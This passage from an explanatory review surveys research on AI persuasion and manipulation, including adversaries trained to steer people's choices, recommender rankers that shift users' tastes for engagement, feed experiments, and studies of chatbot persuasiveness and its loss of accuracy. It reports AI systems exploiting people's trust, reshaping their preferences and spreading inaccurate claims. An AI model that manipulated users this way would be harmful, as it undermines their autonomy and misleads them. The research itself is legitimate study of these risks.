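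2. They trained a second network, the "adversary", by reinforcement learning against this simulated person. The adversary earned a reward whenever the simulated person did what the researchers wanted.
3. They let the adversary play against new people. In two of the three games, the first network kept track of each person's history, and the adversary used this to decide what to do next.

These systems are extremely narrow. The networks that Dezfouli and colleagues used to imitate people had only 3 to 10 units. The adversary for the first game had fewer than 20,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 2.7 billion in Cicero's language model.

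### How equal rewards can favor one option

In the first game, people chose 100 times between two squares on a screen. A smiley face meant they had won a cent, and a sad face meant they hadn't. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. Its goal was to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game.

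Even when both squares pay equally often, one can seem better, because players see only the result for the square they pick. Suppose a shorter game has ten rounds, each square must pay three times, and the target is the left square. The left square pays in the first two rounds, and the player picks it both times. Since the player will probably stay there for a while, the program assigns all three of the right square's rewards to rounds 3, 4 and 5, where the player doesn't see them. In round 6 the player tries the right square, wins nothing and goes back to the left, which pays again in round 7. If the player stays with the left square until the end, it will have paid in three of nine tries, while the player's only try of the right square won nothing.

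The adversary learned to hide rewards in much the same way. Once players had settled on the target, it rewarded them only occasionally, which saved rewards for later. If they strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often to bring them back. The simulated players tended to return to the target after an unsuccessful try at the other square, so the adversary placed a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

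The imitation network had learned from 484 people. When 157 new people played against the adversary, they chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected without steering. The simulated person had chosen it 76.4% of the time, so the imitation was useful but imperfect.

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, the method used by the simulated sellers in the pricing experiments. It got Q-learners to choose the target about 73% of the time, but the simulated people only 58% of the time. The adversary's success depended on details of how people learn, whereas the poker programs could beat people without any information about how people think.

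### Causing mistakes and winning trust

The second game tested attention. In each of 350 rounds, people saw one of two symbols. They had to press the space bar for the common symbol, which appeared 90% of the time, and do nothing for the rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and it got no information about each person's responses. It had trained on a network that imitated 770 people.

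The 139 people who faced the adversary's order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. People make more mistakes with the rare symbol as the game goes on, so the adversary put more of the rare symbols near the end. It didn't put them all there, presumably because players would then have needed to stay alert only briefly. The effect is small, about two extra errors in 350 rounds, but the adversary could change only the order of the symbols.

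In the third game, which involved money and trust, a person received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could send any amount to the adversary. The researchers tripled that amount, and the adversary returned none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the tripled sum. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal. They trained both against a network that imitated 232 people who had played with a partner that repaid at random.

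The selfish adversary, which played against 209 people, began with generous repayments, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Diplodocus had similarly supported Austria's units in Diplomacy before attacking. The selfish adversary earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. The fair adversary played against 155 people and significantly reduced the gap in earnings. The same method could therefore exploit people or treat them fairly, depending on what the researchers rewarded.

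These results do not show that the adversaries were better than people at steering others. Random repayment is an easy standard to beat, and a practiced con artist might have earned more than the selfish network did. For the game with two squares, however, there is a fairly good comparison with human designers.

### A simple rule that worked as well

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) had introduced that game for a competition to test whether precise mathematical models of learning could steer people better than psychological rules of thumb. Entrants could submit a fixed schedule of rewards or a program that reacted to each player's choices. About 6 × 10^46 fixed schedules give each option 25 rewards in 100 rounds, so nobody could try them all.

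Dan and Loewenstein first ran simulations with Q-learners. A simple schedule that put the target's rewards at the beginning and the other option's at the end led the learners to choose the target 55% of the time. A fixed schedule optimized for Q-learners raised this to 64%, and a neural network that reacted to each choice raised it to 70%. Schedules optimized for a different model of learning achieved only 52% or 53%, so optimizing for the wrong model can work less well than a rule of thumb.

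The organizers then tested the entries on 3,521 people. The most successful program was by Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, who describe it in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025). It relied only on the idea that people like regular patterns and dislike losing them, without a mathematical model of learning.

At first, the target option gave a reward on every second try. Later it did so on every third, fourth and then fifth try, before giving rewards more often again near the end. If the player tried the other option, the pattern paused until the player came back. The other option's rewards mostly fell in rounds when the target was also due to give one, so a player following the pattern would pick the target instead. Any remaining rewards for the other option went into the final rounds.

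Two almost identical versions of this program steered 262 people, who chose the target 69.8% of the time on average, about five percentage points more than under the leading fixed schedule. Players collected about 25 rewards each, roughly three quarters of them from the target. These averages imply that the target gave a reward about 27% of the times players chose it, and the other option about 21%. So people chose the target twice as often as the other option even though it rewarded them at only a moderately higher rate, which fits Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' view that the pattern of rewards was itself attractive.

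The steering cost people money, but not much. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28 cents on average, and the rest won 24.6. People might be harder to steer if they had more to lose.

The handwritten program's 69.8% is almost the same as the 70% that Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary achieved under the same rules, with players from the same online labor platform. The comparison is rough because the two groups of players were different, but it gives no reason to call the trained adversary superhuman. The advantage of training is that it also worked in two other games, without anyone having to devise a new psychological trick for each.

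Effects this large may not occur outside the laboratory. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite an analysis of many studies of "nudges", which are attempts to change people's decisions by changing how the options are presented. After correction for the tendency to publish only successes, the average effect was 0.04 standard deviations and may have been zero, while the effect of their own program was 1.16.

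### How a feed ranks posts

A social media platform has far more posts available than anyone will read. A typical feed ranker estimates, from a user's past behavior, how likely the user is to respond to each post in various ways. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁ × P(like) + *w*₂ × P(reply) + …

Suppose a feed gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. An angry political remark with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45, so it appears higher in the feed. The formula doesn't include what the user believes or whether reading the remark benefits the user.

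This ranker optimizes only for the response to the posts it is about to show. According to *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), companies have increasingly optimized for engagement over a longer period, often with reinforcement learning. This creates an incentive to change what people like if some tastes lead to more clicks than others. Training chatbots on users' approval could create the same incentive.

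*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a simple simulation in which a Q-learning program recommended 30 political articles to each user, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One user had a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Each article from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

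If the program always recommended left-wing articles to this user, it would get 12 clicks on average. Suppose instead that showing ten right-wing articles first raised the user's chance of clicking on left-wing ones to 75%. The program would get one click from those ten and 15 from the next 20, for a total of 16. A program that considered only the next click would never do this, because each right-wing article is less likely to be clicked than a left-wing one.

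Kasirzadeh and Evans's program learned this kind of strategy for four of the five simulated users, all except the centrist. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter finding out what they liked. It then recommended mainly right-wing articles, and afterward collected the extra clicks on left-wing ones. The program didn't explicitly model anyone's political opinions.

Carroll and colleagues simulated a short-sighted ranker and a long-run ranker that used reinforcement learning. Some tastes made the simulated users more predictable and therefore easier to engage, and the long-run ranker pushed users strongly toward one of these tastes. It scored 7.49 for engagement, compared with 5.71 for the short-sighted ranker. When Carroll and colleagues scored the same content by users' initial tastes, the long-run ranker got −0.08 and the short-sighted ranker got 1.99. The long-run ranker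 had kept users engaged with content that would have been worth nothing to them at the start.

To prevent this, Carroll and colleagues propose training a model of users on past records, much as Dezfouli and colleagues did, and using it to predict how a new ranker would change people's tastes. The company could then penalize the ranker in training if its content would not have suited users' original tastes, or the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. In the simulation, the penalty raised the ranker's score, judged by users' original tastes, from −0.08 to 6.21 and reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it left the long-run ranker with less engagement than the short-sighted one, and few companies would accept that voluntarily.

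Both simulations show what a ranker can learn if changing people's tastes is possible and rewarded, but they don't show that these conditions hold for real users. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into their simulated users, although they took the idea from research on social media. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded.

### Experiments on real feeds

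*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a large experiment that researchers ran on Facebook and Instagram with the platforms' owner, Meta, for three months around the 2020 US election. They replaced the usual ranked feed of some consenting users with one that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. But their political attitudes and level of polarization did not measurably change. Other experiments from the same collaboration reduced reshared content or content from like-minded sources. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown* reports that those changes didn't affect political attitudes either.

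An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, had a different result. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active American users in the summer of 2023, randomly assigned them to the ranked or the chronological feed without X's involvement, and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people completed the study. Some had previously used the ranked feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could measure both the effect of switching the ranking on and the effect of switching it off.

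| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 pp | −1.6 pp |
| Puts Republican policy priorities first | +4.7 pp | +0.9 pp |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 pp | −1.0 pp |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 pp | −0.8 pp |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 pp | +0.2 pp |

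All the effects of switching the ranking on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Switching the ranking on moved an index of all the questions about policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Neither change affected which party people identified with or their affective polarization, which is how much more warmly they felt toward their own party than toward the other.

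The evidence is good but not overwhelming. Only 1,206 people had been using the chronological feed at the start, so the estimates in the first column are imprecise. For example, the increase in Republican priorities could plausibly be from 0.7 to 8.7 points. The study also relied on self-reports for most people's use of the assigned feed.

In a third experiment, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. The extension moved posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party either up or down. People's feelings toward the other party changed by about two points on a 100-point scale, becoming colder when they saw more of these posts and warmer when they saw fewer.

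### Why the results differ

The experiments on Meta's platforms and on X are more consistent than they seem. On Meta's platforms, Guess and colleagues only switched the ranking off, which had no detectable effect on political attitudes. Switching it off on X had no detectable effect either. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people keep following the accounts they found through the ranked feed.

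Their data support this. Switching the ranking on led people to follow more accounts run by conservative activists, and people who switched it off kept following such accounts. After the seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of those who had not. Removing the ranking a few years later therefore can't show any effect it has already had.

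This explanation isn't certain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed were, for example, older and more educated than those who had kept the default ranked feed. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but the two groups may also have differed in ways nobody measured, such as how much they wanted to control what they read.

The platforms' rankers also selected different content. On Facebook and Instagram, the rankers reduced the amount of political content people saw, which gave them fewer opportunities to change people's politics. X's ranker increased it, raising the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1% and the share of liberal posts only from 32% to 33%. It also cut the share of posts from news organizations from 26.7% to 11.3% and increased the share from political activists.

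The choice of outcome matters too. Switching between X's own feeds changed people's views on Trump and Ukraine but not their affective polarization. Piccardi and colleagues did change affective polarization, in much less time, probably because they selected posts for their hostility. Their ranker was also built for a specific purpose, while X's presumably wasn't and promoted all sorts of posts, including a lot of entertainment.

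Stopping social media use can have a larger effect than changing the feed. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization. In a similar experiment in 2020, deactivation seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

None of these experiments compared a ranking algorithm with a person choosing the posts, so they can't show superhuman influence. A skilled editor with access to the same posts might change opinions more. But no editor could arrange a separate feed for each of millions of people, and even a small effect can matter at that scale.

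### Whether rankers aim to change people

Gauthier and colleagues' experiment shows that a ranker in everyday use changed some people's political opinions, but it doesn't show that the ranker had learned to do so because changed opinions produced more clicks. The posts in the ranked feed had almost five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, so a ranker that selected popular posts without accounting for later effects might have chosen the same ones. Elon Musk's preferences could also have affected the ranking, although an earlier study found that Twitter's ranker already favored right-wing content in 2016, long before he bought the company.

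Kasirzadeh and Evans propose a precise test for whether a ranker exploits its influence over users' tastes. They compare it with the ranker that the same training process would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on what users want. The real ranker is exploiting its influence if and only if the two would make different recommendations. In their simulation, the ranker from the hypothetical world would not recommend right-wing articles to left-wing users, because doing so would gain it no later clicks.

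Nobody has published such a test of a major platform's ranker. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that researchers had not yet measured how much manipulative influence on users' preferences occurs in practice. The field experiments measured changes in opinion but did not examine how the rankers had learned. A platform could run an approximate version of the test with a model of its users, but outsiders lack the ranker and the records needed.

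A ranker that passed the test could still change people. The short-sighted ranker in Carroll and colleagues' simulation also pushed users' tastes in one direction, though less strongly, and it had no incentive to. Rules against long-run engagement objectives would therefore remove one reason for a ranker to manipulate its users, but wouldn't stop it from influencing them by accident.

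## How persuasive power grows with model size, training and information

Unlike a feed ranker, a chatbot writes its own arguments and can answer objections. Researchers have measured how much more persuasive chatbots become when developers make them larger or train them differently. Chatbots have broad abilities, so a persuasive chatbot is weak evidence that a narrow system could persuade people. But if training for persuasion alone could make a small, weak model as persuasive as a large one, that would suggest persuasive skill can grow to some extent without gains in other abilities.

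### Measuring a change of opinion

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Researchers randomly assign some to talk to a chatbot and the rest to a control group that doesn't. Afterward, everyone rates the statement again. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points (pp).

Suppose both groups start at an average of 50. The people who talked to the chatbot finish at 61, and the control group finishes at 52, perhaps because answering the question made them think. The effect is then 9 points rather than 11, because the control group rose by 2 points without the chatbot. This doesn't mean that 9% of people switched sides, since the average would be the same if everyone moved by 9 points or if one person in ten moved by 90.

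### Single messages

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models write more persuasive messages. In spring 2024, 25,982 American adults gave their opinion on one of ten policies, such as abolishing the electoral college. Some first read a message of about 200 words, written by a person or by one of 24 language models. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, and the researchers assumed the largest had at least 300 billion. They gave the 22 open models the same training in following instructions and no training in persuasion.

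A message from a model of average size, 37.9 billion parameters, moved opinion by 5.77 points. The effect grew by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, so a model with ten times as many parameters should be about 2.9 points more persuasive. Growing from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters should therefore help as much as growing from 70 billion to 700 billion, although the second step adds ten times as many parameters.

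Even this curve may overstate the gains among the largest models. Claude 3 Opus, one of the best models of early 2024, was not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human messages, which the researchers had picked because they worked well in an earlier study.

The smallest models may have been unpersuasive mainly because they often failed at the task. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each message one point each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing the correct side. Models that averaged two points or fewer had no estimated persuasive effect. After adjusting for this score, the researchers could no longer detect an effect of model size. The largest models already had the maximum score, so further growth couldn't improve it. However, the researchers did not assign the scores at random, so some other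 advantage of large models could explain the result.

### Conversations with 77,000 people

A much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which had instructions to argue for one of 707 political positions. Conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

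Conversations with a model were more persuasive than a single message from it, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5. About two fifths of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

The researchers measured a model's size by the amount of computing used in its initial training. They then trained a set of open models on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations, so that these models differed mainly in scale. Among them, ten times as much computing added 1.83 points to persuasive power (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25).

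Among models that companies had trained further in their own ways, the gain was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. That interval includes both no gain and the full 1.83, but a direct comparison suggests that the gain was smaller for the companies' models. Grok-3 probably took about 12 times as much computing as GPT-4o, yet it moved opinion by 9.05 points, while the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved it by 11.76. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved it by only 8.62.

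Those two versions of GPT-4o allow a rough comparison between the effects of scale and training. They appear to be the same size and to differ only in post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the newer one was 3.50 points more persuasive. Across all the models, ten times as much computing added 1.59 points. To gain 3.50 points from scale alone, a developer would need 3.50 / 1.59 = 2.2 tenfold increases, or about 160 times as much computing. The 95% interval for the 1.59 estimate implies a range of about 40 to 1,900 times.

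Whichever figure is right, a change in training increased persuasiveness as much as a large increase in scale would have. But nobody outside OpenAI knows what the company changed, and the change may well have improved the model at many other tasks too. The comparison therefore doesn't show that persuasion can improve separately from other abilities.

### A second model that picks the replies

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. They first trained two open models, the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This added 0.26 points, which could easily be chance.

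The other method used a reward model, which scores possible replies:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations for which they knew how far the user's opinion had moved.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on these to predict, from a conversation so far, how persuasive it would turn out to be.
3. In new conversations, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn. The reward model scored them all, and the user saw only the one with the highest score.

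Suppose a user opposes a new railway line. The reward model predicts how many points each possible reply would add to the user's support: 4 for a commuter's story, 9 for figures on journey times, and −3 for calling the user selfish. The user sees the reply with the figures, and the process repeats after the user answers. The reward model only scores replies, and the chatbot itself doesn't change.

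Choosing among possible replies added an average of 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of the two Llama models, which was 7.3 points without it. Hackenburg and colleagues report in the study's preprint that the smaller Llama rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The companies' own models gained only 0.63 points, perhaps because their possible replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

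The small Llama's result is the best evidence so far that persuasion can be a narrow skill. Picking its replies let it match a far more capable model at persuasion without making it better at mathematics or programming. Hackenburg concludes in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that even tiny, easily obtained models can be trained to match the largest commercial ones at persuasion.

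That conclusion somewhat overstates what the small model did. Training the Llama models themselves on persuasive conversations had no clear effect. The gain came from a specially trained GPT-4o that scored every candidate reply, so the system that matched GPT-4o also contained a version of GPT-4o. A much smaller reward model might work as well, since scoring replies is a narrow task, but the researchers didn't test one. Even the small Llama can discuss hundreds of political issues, which makes it far broader than a program that only plays Stratego.

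### Why facts persuade

In each conversation, the chatbot also followed one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The simplest, to be as persuasive as possible, produced an effect of 8.34 points. Telling the chatbot to provide many facts and pieces of evidence produced the largest effect, 10.60 points. Two popular psychological techniques, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the simplest instruction. Moral reframing appeals to the listener's own values, while deep canvassing starts by spending time drawing out the listener's views.

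The researchers then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Information density accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among the companies' models.

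The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims. An instruction to use evidence might also make a chatbot sound more confident or stay closer to the subject, which could account for some of the effect. Still, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also suggests that the number of claims matters, since coached experts could be as persuasive as a chatbot limited to human writing speed and length.

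Chatbots need broad knowledge to produce 25 relevant claims about any of 707 political positions. If facts are what persuade people, chatbots may not need unusual social skill, and persuasion looks less like a separate skill.

### The cost in accuracy

Many of the claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate 466,769 claims from 0 to 100 for accuracy. Its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. But changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

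| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.50 pp | −12.5 pp |
| Reward model added to the Llama models | +2.32 pp | −2.2 pp |
| Llama models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26 pp (not significant) | +4.9 pp |

The instruction to use facts also reduced the newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. Because the model made more claims when given this instruction, users received many more false ones. Ten claims at 78% accuracy would include about two false ones, while 25 claims at 62% would include nine or ten.

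Larger and newer models were not always more accurate. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released over two years earlier.

The evidence suggests that the persuasion did not come from the false claims. Telling the larger Llama to make things up did not make it more persuasive, though this is a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points. Comparing all the conditions gives better evidence. For a given number of claims, conditions with more false claims were not more persuasive. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. If so, a chatbot that made equally many true claims should persuade just as well.

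The researchers estimated what someone could achieve by combining the most effective model, instructions and training. The effect was 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. These conversations averaged 22.5 claims, 30% of which were inaccurate. The estimate is based on only 500 conversations, but the effect is much larger than the 9.4 points of the average condition. A typical leading model of the time had an effect of 10.6 points. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in computing, it would have needed about 2,000 times as much computing to reach 15.9 through scale alone.

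### Whether personal information helps

Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalization made chatbots only slightly more persuasive, although many people worry that chatbots will use personal data to find the argument that works on each individual. Some models received the user's initial opinion and reasons for it, and some also learned from data on age, gender, party and other characteristics. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method of personalizing added more than 1 point.

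A smaller experiment seemed to show a much larger effect. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people held short online debates with GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information raised the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent's side by 81%, compared with a human opponent without it. When the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive 64.4% of the time. Without the information, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than people.

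That doesn't show that personal information helped GPT-4, which would require comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The original article reported a significant difference, with a *p*-value of 0.04. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) changed this to 0.07 to fix a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 49% increase in the odds, but the interval runs from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. With only 150 debates in each of these conditions, the experiment was too small to distinguish a large benefit from none.

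Other studies also disagree about whether tailoring messages to the reader makes them more persuasive. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant difference between GPT-4's tailored and generic messages. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for tailored or interactive messages. By contrast, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), which included seven small studies with 1,788 people in total, reports that ChatGPT's messages had significantly more influence when they matched the reader's psychological profile.

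The estimate of about half a point deserves the most weight because it is by far the most precise, and it falls within the wide range consistent with Salvi and colleagues' data. It may still understate what tailoring can do. A chatbot without a personal profile can already tailor its replies to what the user writes, so the comparison measures only what the extra data add. A survey form also contains much less information about a person than months of private conversations with a chatbot would.

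### Training on real clicks

A company with a large advertising business gets feedback from people as a by-product of its ordinary work. This counters one argument against early superhuman persuasion, that such feedback is expensive. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used this feedback to train AdLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model that rewrites advertisements.

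Advertisers on Facebook often run several versions of an ad with the same picture and audience but different text. Meta's researchers took pairs of such versions and trained a reward model to predict which text got clicks more often. They then used reinforcement learning to train AdLlama to write text with a high value of

predicted appeal − *β* × (departure from the original model) − *α* × length

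The second term penalizes the model for drifting into strange language that happens to score well, and *β* and *α* set the strength of the two penalties. The researchers added the length penalty because the model otherwise tended to write overly long ads. This reward model changed the language model itself, unlike the one in the political study.

In early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model of the same size trained only to imitate good ads. Over ten weeks, AdLlama raised the share of views that led to a click from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7%. Given the standard error, the true gain could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads. Since Facebook favors the versions that perform best, some of the extra clicks may have come from it having more versions to choose from.

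The AdLlama result is good evidence that a company can use ordinary business records to make a small model more effective with real customers. It isn't evidence of superhuman persuasion, because Meta compared AdLlama with another model rather than with professional copywriters, and people can click an ad without changing their beliefs or buying anything. AdLlama learned only from past ads. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a future version could learn continuously from the results of its own ads, which might let it discover approaches that no advertiser has tried.

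### Practicing on simulated listeners

Developers without Meta's data can have one language model practice persuading another. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) bases its method on Bayesian persuasion, a theory of how someone can influence a rational listener by choosing what information to reveal.

Suppose a product suits 30 of every 100 customers, and customers buy it only if the chance that it suits them is at least one half. A shop that tells every customer the truth sells to 30. If it instead recommends the product to those 30 and to 30 of the other 70, half of its recommendations are correct, so all 60 customers buy, even if they know the shop's policy, and sales double. Poker players can use the same kind of calculation to decide how often to bluff.

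Cheng and You trained a 3-billion-parameter model to change the opinion of a simulated listener, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The listener rated claims from 1 to 7, and the model received a higher reward the further the rating moved in the desired direction. Over three rounds of argument, training raised the average shift from 0.21 to 0.38. This is close to the 0.42 achieved by an 8-billion-parameter model without this training, but far below the 1.27 achieved by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

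The trained model also did better with two listeners it hadn't practiced on, so it had learned more than how to persuade one particular listener. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) also reports that a trained persuader remained effective with unfamiliar listener models.

Such results don't show that the same training would work on people. In Cheng and You's experiment, the untrained model shifted the simulated listener Mistral by 1.34 points, over six times as much as it shifted Llama. Changing the listener had a far larger effect than training the persuader. Cheng and You asked 45 people to review transcripts, and the reviewers' judgments suggested that the simulated listener changed its ratings in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. But Cheng and You didn't measure whether the arguments changed the reviewers' own opinions. *Personality-Aware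 Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) lists further problems with simulated listeners, including bias, sensitivity to the wording of their instructions, and behavior that drifts during a conversation.

Dezfouli and colleagues' work on steering choices is a better example for such research, because they tested their programs on real people after testing them in simulation. Only the test on people showed that the simulation had somewhat overstated the effect.

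### How far the curves can be extended

Newer evidence suggests that persuasiveness still increases with capability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI in which models tried to change people's opinions on nine controversial topics. A model's general capability correlated strongly with its persuasive success, and advanced reasoning models did best. Weaker models sometimes strengthened people's original views.

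This can be true even if extra computing hardly helped the companies' models in the *Science* study, because capability also depends on how a company trains a model after its initial training. The correlation counts against the claim that persuasion is a narrow skill, because it suggests that models usually become more persuasive as they get better at other things, even if special training can raise persuasion separately.

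The existing data are consistent with very different predictions of how these trends would continue in models thousands of times larger. In the study of single messages, the best-fitting curve predicts that a model with 30 trillion parameters would be only 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion, while a power law predicts a gain of perhaps 5 points. When Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well each curve predicted a model left out of the calculation, the best-fitting curve was only slightly more accurate, with an average error of 1.40 compared with 1.51 for the power law.

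For conversations, a straight line fitted the data as well as a curve, so the gain from each tenfold increase in computing showed no clear sign of shrinking. But the largest models on that line are proprietary, and the newest of them date from early 2025. Outsiders can only estimate their size and don't know how their training differs. A single change in training made GPT-4o more persuasive by a larger margin than a hundredfold increase in computing would have, and a curve based on size cannot predict such changes.

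The number of claims can't grow forever either. At 0.30 points per claim, 100 extra claims would move opinion by 30 points, but few people would read them all. The participants in these experiments were paid, and people elsewhere may not stay for a long political argument with a chatbot.

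## Chatbots against champion debaters and professional fundraisers

The experiments on model size and training mostly compared chatbots with one another or with no persuasion. To learn whether a program persuades better than people, researchers have to test it against skilled persuaders. IBM did this publicly in 2019 with a program that could only debate.

### A program built only to debate

IBM began work on Project Debater in 2012. Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021), in *An autonomous debating system*, explain that a single neural network seemed unlikely to manage a whole debate, so they divided the work among four modules:

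1. Argument mining searches about 400 million newspaper articles for sentences that bear on the motion (the proposal under debate). Neural networks rank the sentences and judge which side each one supports.
2. A knowledge base holds general arguments that people wrote or edited. In a debate about banning almost anything, for example, the program can argue that a ban would create a black market.
3. The rebuttal module lists claims the opponent might make, looks for them in a transcript of the opponent's speech, and picks a reply.
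4. A module that follows fixed rules removes repetition, groups the remaining arguments by theme and fits them into a template.

Project Debater could talk about a wide range of subjects, but debating them was all it could do.

In February 2019, Project Debater argued before an audience that governments should subsidize preschools, against Harish Natarajan, a finalist at the 2016 world championship. Each side had 15 minutes to prepare and up to ten minutes to speak, and the winner was whoever gained more votes during the debate. Natarajan won, according to Nature Asia. But 79% of the audience had supported subsidies beforehand and 13% had opposed them, so Project Debater could win over at most 21% of the audience, while Natarajan could win over up to 87%.

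Ratings of Project Debater's speeches are better evidence. Crowd workers read opening speeches on 78 motions without knowing who or what had produced them. Project Debater scored well above every other automatic system, including one based on GPT-2, an early language model. Its scores were close to those of expert debaters but significantly lower. For the later speeches, Slonim and colleagues compared it only with simple controls, so the ratings don't show how its rebuttals compared with an expert's.

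The program made some mistakes that no human debater would make. On a motion to increase the use of artificial insemination, it included arguments about livestock. Its worst-rated debates were also short, because its strict filters often left it with little material. In a separate set of 36 motions, it averaged 1,496 words in the best-rated debates and 793 in the worst-rated.

Slonim and colleagues concluded that debating, unlike board games, was outside AI's "comfort zone". A game has a clear winner and a fixed set of moves, and a program can win with tactics that nobody understands, whereas a debater's audience has to follow the argument. There were also far too few recorded debates to train on. These were good reasons to doubt that the methods behind the poker programs would produce a champion debater. Language models avoided the shortage of debates by learning from text of every kind.

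### Rough parity with people

An early meta-analysis, Huang and Wang's *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants and found machines and people about equally persuasive overall. The machines ranged from virtual assistants to robot journalists, so the result is weak evidence about language models in particular.

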